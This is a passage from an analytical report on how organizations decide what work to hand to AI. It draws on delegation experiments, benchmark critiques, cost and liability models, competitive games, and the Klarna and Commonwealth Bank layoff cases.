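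The diagram experiment also showed some signs of projection. Errors on easy diagrams lowered participants' stated expectations of AI more than errors on hard ones did. After five errors, people who rarely read or watch anything about AI also bid less if the errors were on easy diagrams.

Participants may also have reacted too little to the number of errors. Someone who expected the AI to keep the success rate they had seen, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid $0.20 less after five errors than after one. Actual bids fell by only $0.06. But participants had to write the AI's instructions themselves, and some may have thought they could get better results than they had seen.

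### From benchmark to job

All of these experiments tested individuals playing for small sums, and the AI was often simulated or years out of date. Kelly and colleagues still found a mismatch between what is hard for people and what is hard for AI in systems from late 2026. It is less clear whether firms make the same mistakes. A firm can keep records that are more reliable than one person's memory and have several people check a decision, but a single executive's impression can also decide for a whole department. Expertise may not be enough protection either. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that researchers who see an AI give humanlike answers may expect its performance to generalize as a person's would.

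Firms can also consult published benchmark scores, which raises a similar problem. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes how testing experts divide the reasoning from a test to a decision into separate inferences. A company that buys an invoice system because of its benchmark score makes four assumptions, each of which needs its own evidence: that the score reflects the quality of the AI's answers, that the AI would do as well on similar questions, that success on such questions means success on the company's own invoices, and that the resulting error rate is low enough to let the system release payments.

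Many benchmarks are weak evidence even for what they are supposed to measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes a review that examined 445 research articles on benchmarks in detail. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), more than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition of what they measured or none at all, and slightly under half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks for the same concept often rank models quite differently. Developers often publish results from only one bias test when they release a model, so a buyer would not see the disagreement.

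An accurate average can also mislead. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares an AI to a bridge whose supports stand alternately 2 and 8 meters apart. The average gap is 5 meters, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the way on the long spans, so the average gap they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. A user who can tolerate 6 meters would wrongly accept the bridge based on the published average. If the user could see the supports, they would do best to use only the short spans, so rejecting the whole bridge would waste those.

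The example depends on a benchmark that counts every gap equally. A test that samples a company's own work, in proportion to how often each kind comes up, would give the right figure of 6.8. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) likewise accepts that tests built from representative samples of a job can support claims about that job, and that simpler measures of ability can too if someone has shown that they predict performance in that field. Inferring job performance from a benchmark can therefore be sound, but the buyer needs evidence that the two are connected.

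Little direct evidence exists about how buyers use benchmarks, but what exists suggests that specialists are wary of them. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against using them. A low score could stop a deployment, but a high score did not guarantee one, and people in product development and policy often wanted to run further tests of their own. The paper cites a hospital study that supports their caution, in which none of five AI tools met the expectations that their measured accuracy had created.

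Executives who sign contracts may know less about benchmarks than these interviewees did. In a Fortune opinion piece (2025), consultants warn business leaders against choosing models by leaderboard alone. Their warning suggests that some companies do this, but it isn't evidence of how many.

*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends that financial firms compare models separately for each area of business, partly because developers may publish only selected scores. Its rankings vary substantially between areas. If a model does well on IT management but poorly on regulatory compliance, the firm can commission extra tests for compliance alone. Because rankings vary by area, a low overall score is also a poor reason to reject a model. A bank that considers only the models at the top of a general ranking may exclude the one best suited to its work, and it won't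 have the test results that would reveal the mistake.

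## How well people judge when to delegate to an algorithm

People may handle some cases better than an AI that is good at that kind of work overall. A clerk, for example, might have to choose between checking an awkward invoice and passing it to the AI. If both options cost the same and mistakes do equal harm, the better choice is whichever of the two is more likely to be right about that invoice. The clerk has to estimate both the AI's chance of being right and their own, and can get either estimate wrong. Debates about trust in algorithms usually concern the estimate of the AI, but people also misjudge their own accuracy.

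### Aversion and appreciation

The findings of two well-known papers seem to conflict on whether people trust algorithms. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than the alternative. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people follow advice more closely when they think it comes from an algorithm.

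Dietvorst and colleagues ran five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, participants played admissions officers at a business school and predicted how real students had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Some participants saw how 15 of the model's predictions had turned out, some saw how 15 of their own had, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own for ten more students.

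The model's predictions were off by 22 percentile points on average and people's by 27. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not. The same thing happened when participants ranked American states by airline passengers, a task on which people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Of the participants who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the model do better. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, even those who saw the model do better were significantly less likely to choose it than people who had not seen it perform. Seeing their own larger mistakes did not significantly reduce participants' willingness to rely on themselves.

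Participants who had seen no results greatly overestimated the model. In the largest study, they expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it did so for only 6. Those who had seen ten of its predictions expected about 15. Seeing predictions thus made people's beliefs about the model more accurate but their choices worse. One reason is that most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, so a modest loss of confidence in the model was enough to change their decision.

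Logg and colleagues asked a different question. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below the truth. Some read that the estimate came from an algorithm, others that it came from earlier participants. Everyone could then revise their guess, and the researchers calculated

weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

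Logg and colleagues found that participants moved their estimates an average of 45% of the way toward advice from an algorithm and 30% of the way toward advice from other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was then advised 163 would move to 152 if the advice came from an algorithm and 149 if it came from people. Participants also gave more weight to an algorithm's advice when they predicted the chart positions of songs and how attractive one stranger would find another. Other researchers, asked to predict the result of the attraction experiment, expected people to favor human advice.

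The two findings are compatible, because Logg's participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. Most of them also used it only as advice and gave the final answer themselves. One experiment tested delegation, using Dietvorst's airline task without showing anyone past results. In it, 88% let the algorithm determine their bonus when the alternative was another participant, and 66% did when the alternative was their own estimate. People seem fairly willing to use an algorithm at first, less willing when it would replace their own judgment, and even less willing once they have seen it fail.

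People can show appreciation in this sense and still give an algorithm's advice too little weight. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that an algorithm's estimate drew on the guesses of 314 people. Such an average is usually much better than one person's guess, so participants should have more or less adopted it, but they gave it a weight of only 0.34. A group of 70 national security professionals, despite their experience in the field, gave little weight to advice from any source. With the algorithm's advice, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants who received the same advice, though this comparison rests on only three forecasts.

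*In Praise of Computation* (2025) reports that people divide about equally when they simply choose between a person and an algorithm in a variety of settings. Many shift toward the algorithm when they learn something about it, but many others do not. People's reluctance to use an algorithm can also depend on how much control they keep. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. A company whose clerks avoid a good AI could therefore let them make small corrections to its output, though it would need to check that the corrections do not make the results worse.

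### Knowing what one knows

Dietvorst's participants had to choose one forecaster for a whole set of cases. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) let people decide case by case. They recruited 449 people online to label 100 photographs, with ten possible labels for each and five cents for each correct answer. An image-recognition AI labeled 77 of the same photographs correctly.

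Some participants worked alone. Others knew the AI's overall accuracy and could click a button to pass it any photograph. Another group labeled every photograph without help, and the researchers used their answers to calculate what would have happened if the AI had chosen which photographs to pass to people. In that calculation, the AI kept a photograph only if its confidence score was at least 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone.

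| Who labels the photographs | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People, who can pass photographs to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI, which passes uncertain photographs to people | 87.0% |
| Whichever of the two would be right, if either would | 89.9% |

The option to delegate raised people's accuracy by so little that the difference could be due to chance. They would have done better if they had delegated every photograph to the AI. The potential gain was large, because the average person working alone got about 28 photographs wrong and the AI would have got about 18 of those right. Someone who knew exactly which photographs they would get wrong, and delegated only those, could have reached 89.9% accuracy. Participants achieved about an eighth of that potential gain.

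Fügener and colleagues attribute the failure to poor metaknowledge, meaning that people did not know which photographs they could label correctly. Among the easier photographs, participants delegated the harder ones more often, as they should have. But difficulty made no difference to how often they delegated the 41 photographs that fewer than 70% of people could label.

In a second study, 453 new participants rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. On the photographs they kept rather than delegated, they were right 43% of the time at the lowest rating, 52% and 68% at the next two, and 87% at the highest. So they had some idea of their own limits. But they delegated only 13.1% of the photographs and kept many that they were unsure about.

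The researchers then taught one group the rule to delegate every photograph to the algorithm unless they were completely certain. For another group, the software applied the rule automatically.

| Group in the second study | Photographs passed to the AI | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Rule explained | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule applied automatically | 33.5% | 77.5% |

Participants who learned the rule more than doubled their use of the AI, so aversion does not explain their earlier reluctance very well. But their accuracy rose by only 1.9 points, which could be due to chance. The automatic rule brought a small but statistically significant improvement over no rule. Neither group did significantly better than the AI alone.

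The rule helped so little because it relied on the same faulty self-assessment. People following it gave up photographs they rated 3, although they would probably have labeled about two-thirds of them correctly. They also kept the photographs they felt certain about, including the roughly 13% they got wrong.

The photographs that people found difficult were probably harder for the AI too. If participants under the automatic rule were right about 87% of the photographs they kept, the AI must have been right about only 59% of those it received. This estimate is rough because some participants may have exaggerated their certainty to avoid losing photographs to the AI. Still, a clerk who gives the AI only the hardest invoices should not expect it to match its average accuracy.

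The AI made better choices because its confidence scores were informative. They averaged 76.9%, almost exactly its true accuracy. Delegating to a person gave better results than the AI working alone for all but three of the 146 people whose answers the researchers used. In a later test with blurrier photographs, the AI's accuracy alone fell to 54%, but handing the uncertain ones to people would still have raised overall accuracy to about 63%. That figure uses the confidence threshold that turned out to work best, which a company would not know in advance.

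These results are evidence that participants allocated the photographs poorly. Much of the error came from delegating to the AI too seldom, and when participants did delegate, they often chose the wrong photographs.

### Information that improves the choice

Feedback made no detectable difference to how often people delegated or how accurate they were when Fügener and colleagues tested it with 289 participants in 2021. Some participants saw the correct answer after every photograph, along with their own answer and the AI's, so they could compare their record with the AI's. They delegated 12.4% of the time and were 54.4% accurate, compared with 12.0% and 53.4% for those who received no feedback.

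These participants were much less accurate than the earlier ones, perhaps because the quality of online workers fell during the pandemic. Many may have ignored the feedback. Delegating every photograph to the AI would have raised their accuracy by more than 20 points, but half of them delegated no more than about one in a hundred. Unlike in Dietvorst's studies, seeing the AI's mistakes did not reduce delegation, but these participants delegated so little that it could hardly have fallen further.

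*Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) found that more specific information had a better effect. The 240 participants had to judge whether each of 12 Americans earned more than $50,000 a year, given the person's age, education, occupation and working hours. They could delegate any of these judgments to an AI that was more accurate than they were. One group could see how income varied with each characteristic, for example what share of people in an occupation earned more than $50,000. Another could see how accurate the AI was for people with each characteristic. A third group could see both, and a fourth could see neither.

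People who saw both the income figures and the AI's accuracy were right 7.2 percentage points more often than people who saw neither, a little under one extra correct answer out of 12. Either kind of information alone raised people's accuracy by less than three points, and those gains could be due to chance. People who saw only the income figures became more confident in themselves and delegated less than those who saw only the AI's accuracy.

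The result fits the comparison a clerk has to make, since income figures help people judge whether they can answer correctly and accuracy figures help them judge whether the AI can. The group with both did not delegate significantly more cases than the group with neither, so Spitzer and colleagues credit its success to a better choice of cases. The income figures also helped people answer the questions they kept, which may explain part of the gain, and the experiment can't fully separate this effect from that of better delegation.

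### Trust, checking and polished results

In many jobs people can also let the AI do the work and then check it. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) asked 56 people, mostly computer science and engineering students in Milan, to judge an AI's answers to questions about short videos. Each participant saw seven answers, giving 392 trials. After each answer, they rated their trust in the AI and said what they would do with a similar video in future. They chose to use the AI and verify its work in 58.7% of trials, to reject its help in 29.1%, and to delegate fully in 12.2%.

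Participants were much more likely to favor delegation when they trusted the AI more than they usually did, and they combined low trust with full delegation in only three trials. But even when trust was high, they chose to verify or reject the AI's work 79.3% of the time. High trust therefore does not automatically lead to delegation, at least among people who know AI well. Participants also became somewhat more willing to delegate as the session went on, although their trust did not rise. Chiatti and colleagues could not tell whether this came from learning, familiarity or fatigue.

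It is hard to say whether these participants were too cautious. Nearly half of them saw only correct answers, which the researchers had presented as the AI's, so many of the checks they planned would have found no errors. But the participants had no way of knowing that.

People can also delegate differently from how they say they would. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use an AI agent on a data-science task that the company had used in hiring (*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*). Participants' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed in the work.

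Participants had to build a model to predict which employees would leave. The instructions stated that the data did not record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute. When the researchers gave the agent only the instructions, it built the substitute from some of the same figures it then used to make predictions. The model appeared more than 90% accurate, but it was only recovering its own inputs. Of the 15 participants who produced a trained model, 11 submitted one with this flaw.

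Participants who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to submit invalid work. Those who had trusted AI more at the start felt more confident in their results, which were no better than anyone else's. On average, experts understood what they had submitted better than novices did, but three of the eight experts showed no understanding of it. One of those three had handed the work to several AI agents and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

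The study had 20 participants, all from one company, so it gives only a rough idea of how common such mistakes are. The 30-minute limit also encouraged people to delegate, because the researchers had chosen a task that nobody could finish properly in that time without help. But unlike with the photographs, people could over-delegate on this task without noticing, because the work looked complete and its main flaw made it look more accurate.

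In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose a task that was beyond the AI of the time and gave it to management consultants. Consultants who used the AI were less accurate than those who did not. AI has improved greatly since then, so the same task would be a poor test of current systems, but accepting a plausible answer is still a danger with any question the AI can't handle.

After the work is done, people may also misjudge how much an AI helped them. Ma and colleagues recount a 2025 trial by METR, a research group that evaluates AI, in which experienced software developers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The slowdown is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026, but the developers' mistake is a reason not to rely on staff surveys alone to judge whether an AI saves time.

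### From individual users to organizations

In these experiments, people relied too little on an AI when they had watched it make mistakes or when it would have replaced their own judgment. They relied on it too much when its work looked finished and they lacked the knowledge or time to check it. Managers deciding whether to hand over a whole task are often closer to the second situation, since they may never see an invoice and the AI would replace somebody else's judgment.

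Both differences probably make managers more willing to delegate than their clerks. Logg's participants chose the algorithm more often when the alternative was another person than when it was themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to use algorithms more readily when they don't see the errors. Their participants who had seen no results expected about five times as many exact predictions as the model could deliver. An executive might therefore be too eager to hand over work that the clerks are too reluctant to give up. None of these studies compared executives and clerks in the same company, so this is a prediction.

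An organization that keeps separate records for each kind of case doesn't have to rely on anyone's metaknowledge, but it loses that advantage if the people who decide what to delegate see only averages across all cases.

Suppose the invoice system from the earlier example, which errs on 5% of invoices overall, errs on 3% of typed invoices and 13% of photographed ones. One invoice in five is photographed. The clerks err on 2% of each kind, and the costs per invoice are still $12 for a clerk and $1 for the AI.

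| Cost of 10,000 invoices | Each error loses $200 | Each error loses $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks check everything | $160,000 | $320,000 |
| AI checks everything | $110,000 | $510,000 |
| AI checks typed invoices, clerks check photographs | $88,000 | $312,000 |

A manager who compared only the averages would give the AI all of the invoices if each error cost $200 and none if each cost $1,000. At $200, the company would over-delegate the photographs and lose $22,000 compared with dividing the work. At $1,000, it would under-delegate the typed invoices and lose $8,000.

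## How cost pressure and competition push work onto AI

A manager may give work to an AI even when they know exactly how often it will fail. At the earlier prices, with a loss of $1,000 per error, giving an invoice to the AI saves $11 in processing but adds $30 in expected losses from errors, so the company loses $19 on average. The manager may still do it if their accounts include the $11 saving but exclude most of the $30 in losses.

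### Savings now, errors later

The saving appears in the next payroll, while a wrong payment may stay hidden until a supplier complains or an auditor finds it. Suppose the company processes 1,000 invoices a month and errors take nine months to surface. At the end of the first year, the accounts show $132,000 in savings and only $90,000 in extra losses, all from the first three months' invoices. The manager can report a gain of $42,000 on a year's work that will eventually leave the company $228,000 worse off. The losses don't overtake the savings until the fifteenth month, and by then the clerks have probably found other jobs.

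Impatience alone can't justify this decision. The company would have to discount the future at about 280% a year for an $11 saving today to be worth a $30 loss nine months from now.

Some losses never reach the accounts. If the company pays an invoice twice and nobody notices, the error isn't counted against the AI. A supplier tired of payment mistakes may raise prices without saying why. If the company traces only $10 of $30 in extra losses to the AI, it compares that $10 with a saving of $11 and concludes that the handover saves money.

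The timing of costs can also discourage a worthwhile handover to AI. Setting up an AI system costs money before it saves any, so a manager with a tight budget this year may turn down a system that would pay for itself in two years.

### Who saves and who pays

Errors often fall on someone other than the person who chose the AI. The head of the invoice department gets credit for a smaller wage bill, while the purchasing department deals with the angry suppliers. If the manager bears a share s of the cost of errors, the handover looks worthwhile whenever

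s × (e_A − e_H) × L < c_H − c_A

If an error costs $1,000, a manager gains by handing invoices to AI as long as they bear less than about 37% of that cost. A manager who bears a quarter of it gains $3.50 per invoice, while the company loses money.

The threshold falls as errors become more expensive, reaching 3.7% at $10,000 an error, so even a manager who bears a small part of the losses should become more careful. But a manager can lose no more than a bonus or a job, and a company can't pay out more than it owns, so losses beyond those limits don't affect the decision.

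A bad split between credit and blame can also lead managers to give AI too little work. If each error costs $200, the AI saves $11 per invoice and adds $6 in error costs. A manager who takes the blame for every error but gets credit for less than 55% of the savings will leave the work with the clerks, which costs the company $5 per invoice.

Similar problems arise between companies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on Shavell's economic analysis of accident law, in which liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. Anyone who bears none of the loss will do too little to prevent it. With AI, the supervisor who approves the last step may be liable for an error that began in the design of the system's memory, while the designer is not. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds that when harms are delayed and spread over many people,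 the share of the loss borne by the company using the AI shrinks toward zero. Buyers who can't tell checked work from unchecked work then choose whichever is cheaper, so suppliers who check their work lose business.

Making the AI's supplier liable for errors may not increase investment in safety. In the model from *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), the supplier passes the cost on through higher fees, and safety investment and profits stay the same. However, a higher fee could improve the customer's decision, because the manager would see the cost of errors before signing. If the supplier covered every $1,000 error and charged for doing so, its fee would rise from $1 to at least $51 per invoice.

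### A game between two rivals

A company that pays for all its own errors may still hand over work early for fear of losing clients. Consider two firms that check and pay invoices for other businesses. Each handles 10,000 invoices a year, and a better AI will be ready in a year's time. The game rests on four assumptions:

- Handing over now costs a firm $190,000 over the year, because it loses $19 per invoice after compensating clients for errors.
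- The AI pays invoices the same day. If only one firm uses it, clients worth $250,000 in future profit move to that firm.
- If both firms use it, or neither does, no clients move.
- The firms choose once, at the same time, and clients can't compare error rates before choosing a firm.

| | Rival waits | Rival hands over now |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | $0 | −$250,000 |
| Firm hands over now | +$60,000 | −$190,000 |

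Whatever the rival does, the firm is $60,000 better off handing the task to the AI now. The rival reasons the same way, so both hand it over and each loses $190,000, though neither would have lost anything if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even if neither firm is mistaken about the AI.

Handing work over early pays off because the clients at stake are worth more than the early handover costs. Higher liability for errors can reverse this. The firms already compensate clients in full, at $1,000 per error, and waiting becomes the better choice only if they must pay more than $1,200. Reputation can also reverse it by reducing the number of clients a firm can gain. If clients learn about the errors and more than 24% of the business that moved goes back, both firms do better to wait.

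The game changes if a firm gains less from moving first than it loses from moving second. Suppose new clients are expensive to take on, so the early firm gains only $150,000 while the waiting firm still loses $250,000. A firm that expects its rival to wait now prefers to wait, but one that expects its rival to move will move too. A believable promise to wait could then keep both firms from moving, whereas in the original version each firm would have a reason to break it.

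The table leaves out what clients gain. If same-day payment is worth more than $19 per invoice to them, an early handover is worthwhile overall even though both firms lose money on it.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, analyze a related game in which the loss comes from falling demand. Laid-off workers spend less, which hurts every firm in the industry. With N identical firms, each keeps its whole saving from automation but bears only 1/N of the demand it destroys. If s is the saving per task, ℓ the lost demand per task, and k a measure of how quickly further automation becomes more difficult, then

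share of tasks each firm automates = (s − ℓ/N) / k

share that would be best for the firms together = (s − ℓ) / k

In the paper's illustration, s is 70% of a wage and ℓ is 35%. Two firms would then automate 1.5 times as much as is best for them jointly, and a very large number of firms would automate twice as much as is best for them. A monopolist would automate the amount that is best for it. The AI in this model does every task as well as a person, so the firms automate too much without giving it tasks beyond its competence. The illustration also assumes that workers spend half their income on the products of the industry that employs them, a share that is far too high for most industries.

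Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies developers racing to build AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. A disaster would hurt both rivals equally no matter which caused it, so the risk doesn't affect either's decision about whether to move first, and even an enormous risk does not slow the race. That conclusion doesn't apply to tasks like processing invoices, where a firm that waits avoids losses from errors its own AI system would have made. Tan also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, while most firms that adopt an AI system a year late survive.

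Competition between ordinary firms is easier to model than to observe. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas mention one suggestive case, the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Rivals who believe him have a reason to hurry, but his statement does not show that any did.

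### Cuts made before the savings

There is better evidence that companies act on savings from AI that they have not yet made. Harvard Business Review reported in January 2026 on a survey of 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries. Only 2% of their organizations had made large staff cuts tied to AI already in use, but almost 60% had cut back or frozen hiring because they expected gains later (Bacudo, 2026, *Expected AI gains prompt hiring freezes before returns are proven*).

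The Return on AI Institute, which published the survey, compared these figures in the title of its press release, *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026). The comparison is unfair because the 2% covers only large cuts, while the 60% includes companies that just stopped hiring. A hiring freeze is also easier to reverse than a layoff and doesn't by itself give an AI any authority.

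Organizations seem to expect AI to reduce headcount much more often than it does. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026), 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organization's headcount, but only 14% reported a reduction a year later. Still, 39% now expect one in the coming year.

Nita Chhinzer, a management researcher at the University of Guelph, says the recent layoffs are perhaps the first "proactive cuts where the financial savings hadn't happened yet." In Canadian HR Reporter's *Are you sure you should be cutting those roles?* (2026), she blames technology companies' optimistic forecasts and vendors' promises of 20% to 30% more output. On this account, executives cut jobs early because they believed the AI would soon be ready, so they acted on too much trust in AI as much as on cost pressure.

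Savings targets are a clearer sign of cost pressure. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) cites an analyst at the research firm Gartner who told Computerworld that more than half of the large companies Gartner advises had received a target to meet through AI. A manager with such a target has to find work to hand over to AI, even if none is suitable. A manager who misses the target is sure to suffer for it, while errors are only probable and may fall on someone else.

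### Commonwealth Bank and Klarna

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia told its staff union that it would cut 90 jobs. It planned to replace 45 of them with an AI voice bot on its customer inquiry line, American Banker reported in *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank claimed that AI had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. Staff disagreed, and the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and sending team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

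The bank withdrew the 45 job cuts in August and apologized. Its initial assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations," a spokesperson told Information Age, an Australian technology publication.

Both accounts of the calls could be true, because the bot may have handled 2,000 calls a week while the total grew by more than that. The union reports that management admitted it had not properly considered that the increase would last for months. If so, the bank misjudged how much work would remain for people, and the case is little evidence of how well the bot answered calls. The bank's figure also looks like a weak reason for the cuts. Spread over 45 jobs, 2,000 calls a week is about nine per job per working day, which seems low for full-time call-center work unless the calls were long or the staff had other duties.

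The bank had to correct this mistake within weeks because the workers it would have harmed could see the phone queue and had a union to act for them. Customers who received wrong answers from a bot would have been less likely to notice and less able to force a change.

In February 2024, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, chief executive of the Swedish payments company Klarna, said that its new AI assistant meant "superior experiences for our customers at better prices" (Fortune, 2024). The company said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

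Klarna then began testing a group of remote workers, hoping they would replace the few thousand human agents it used through outside firms, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. It kept its AI assistant, saying in a statement quoted by CX Dive, "AI gives us speed. Talent gives us empathy." CX Today's *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* treats the change as a refinement. In November 2026, a spokesperson told Fortune that Klarna had directly hired a "small number" of skilled people and needed human agents for "complex, sensitive cases" (Joshua Hong, *'AI rebounding'*, 2026).

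Siemiatkowski's remark about cost is unusually strong evidence that cost pressure contributed to a poor handover, but it is not evidence that Klarna knew the AI was unready. Three months earlier, he had told Bloomberg that AI could already do every human job. A company that wants the savings may find it easier to believe that the AI is good enough, so cost pressure and overconfidence in the AI are hard to separate even when an executive speaks openly.

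Few customer-service departments had gone as far as Klarna. In October 2025 Gartner surveyed 321 customer-service leaders and found that only 20% had reduced headcount while adopting AI, according to TechSpot. Gartner later predicted that half of the businesses that had cut customer-service jobs would refill them under new job titles by 2027.

### What the rehiring surveys measure

Several companies have asked employers or workers whether layoffs blamed on AI lasted. All of them sell products or services to employers worried about staffing. SHL sells tests of employees' skills, Robert Half recruits staff, and Orgvue makes workforce-planning software. Careerminds helps companies manage layoffs and, as Innovative Human Capital notes, also sells a system for mapping their employees' skills. The SHL and Robert Half results below come from Joshua Hong's article, and the Orgvue result comes from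 Forkast.

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SHL, June–July 2026 | 1,029 employed Americans | 19.1% said AI had replaced them and their employer had later asked them back |
| Robert Half, July 2026 | US hiring managers whose organizations had cut jobs because of AI | 32% had restored the same or similar jobs |
| Orgvue, 2025 | Business leaders who had made staff redundant because of AI | 55% called it the wrong decision |
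| Careerminds, February 2026 | 600 personnel managers whose organizations had made layoffs | 12.3% said the layoffs caused more problems than they solved |

SHL also surveyed 1,007 people in Britain, where the figure was 13%. Its American result can't be right as a measure of layoffs. About 160 million Americans have jobs, so 19.1% would be roughly 30 million people. From the start of 2025 through October 2026, the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 176,000 announced job cuts that employers attributed to AI. Employers surely fail to announce some cuts or to mention AI, but that could hardly explain why one figure is more than 150 times the other.

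Other data support this. In a February 2026 Gallup survey of 23,717 employed Americans, described by 4 Corner Resources, only 1% of those who had been laid off gave AI or automation as the main reason. The personnel-data company Visier found that employers rehire about 5.3% of the people they lay off, whatever the reason, according to Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025). SHL's respondents may have counted a change of duties as being replaced, or answered carelessly. Fortune's headline made SHL's figure sound more plausible by presenting it as the share of replaced workers who were asked back, but it is a share of everyone surveyed.

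Robert Half's 32% is more believable because it covers only organizations that had cut jobs for AI. But restoring a job does not always mean the AI failed. Among managers who restored jobs, 40% said the work needed knowledge of the organization that AI could not replace and 38% said it needed more human checking than expected, while 39% cited business growth. In a similar list in Human Resources Director's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?*, 37% said teams had not fully or consistently adopted the AI tools, a failure of planning or training that a more accurate AI would not have fixed.

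Regret is also an uncertain measure. TNW's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* credits the research firm Forrester with the same 55% figure that Orgvue found, so the two findings may not be independent. In the Careerminds survey, 21.4% said AI had fully replaced the jobs without operational problems, and another 66.1% said it had successfully replaced some of them. A manager could truthfully report partial success in one survey and regret in another.

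Some of the layoffs had little to do with AI. Fortune (2026) calls it "AI washing" when companies use AI to explain ordinary cuts, and the Finance Sector Union accused Commonwealth Bank of doing this. If a company never gave the work to an AI, rehiring people to do it is not evidence that it delegated too much. Companies have an incentive to cite AI because investors are likely to prefer a story about technology to one about weak sales.

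Layoffs can be a sensible plan even for an employer that expects to rehire some of the people. Gartner forecasts that employers will need to rehire 30% of the people they lay off because of AI by 2029. If the other 70% of cuts last, the layoffs still save the employer money unless each rehire costs more than 2.3 times what each lasting cut saves. This calculation leaves out the errors made before the rehiring and the harm to the people who lost their jobs.

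Forecasters disagree about how expensive reversals will be. Gartner expects rehiring to cost employers more, and in SHL's survey 51% of the people asked back wanted a substantial raise. Forrester expects employers to refill jobs abroad or at much lower wages. If Forrester is right, workers will bear much of the cost of these failures, and employers will have less reason to be careful next time.

### The cost of waiting

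Delaying a handover also costs money. At $200 an error, a company with 10,000 invoices a month forgoes $50,000 in savings for each month it puts off using a competent AI. It may also lose clients to rivals in the meantime. A handover can achieve a lot without removing the need for people. Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Work AI Handed Back* that the AI agent in IBM's personnel department answers 94% of staff queries while the company triples its graduate hiring.

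Whether to start at once depends largely on how easily the company can reverse the decision. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the AI errs on 5% of invoices and saves $5 per invoice, and a 10% chance that it errs on 20% and loses $25 per invoice. The expected gain is $2 per invoice, and a three-month test would forgo $60,000 in expected savings. If the company would discover a high error rate just as quickly in live use, and could call the clerks back from other work at once, it should skip the test.

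If the company has dismissed the clerks and would need six more months to rebuild the team, starting at once adds an expected loss of $150,000. Testing first is then better by $90,000, unless waiting would also lose the company clients worth more than that.

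## How limits and checks loosen after the first handover

Klarna and Commonwealth Bank each announced a decision that they could later regret, but organizations often over-delegate without any such decision. An organization approves a small use of AI with careful checks, nothing seems to go wrong, and people relax the limits one at a time until the AI is doing work that nobody assessed.

### How a limited use grows

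Suppose the invoice company's AI at first handles only typed invoices for small amounts, and a clerk checks every payment before it goes out. The AI makes errors on 3% of these invoices, and each error costs the company $200. Checking costs $3 per invoice and catches 80% of the errors.

After three quiet months, a supervisor reduces checking to one invoice in four. Later, someone raises the payment limit, so the average error now costs $1,000. Then a branch office starts sending photographed invoices, which grow to a fifth of the total. The AI makes errors on 13% of the photographed invoices.

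| Step | AI's error rate | Loss per error | Errors caught | AI, full cost per invoice | Clerk, full cost per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited start | 3% | $200 | 80% | $5.20 | $16 |
| Fewer checks | 3% | $200 | 20% | $6.55 | $16 |
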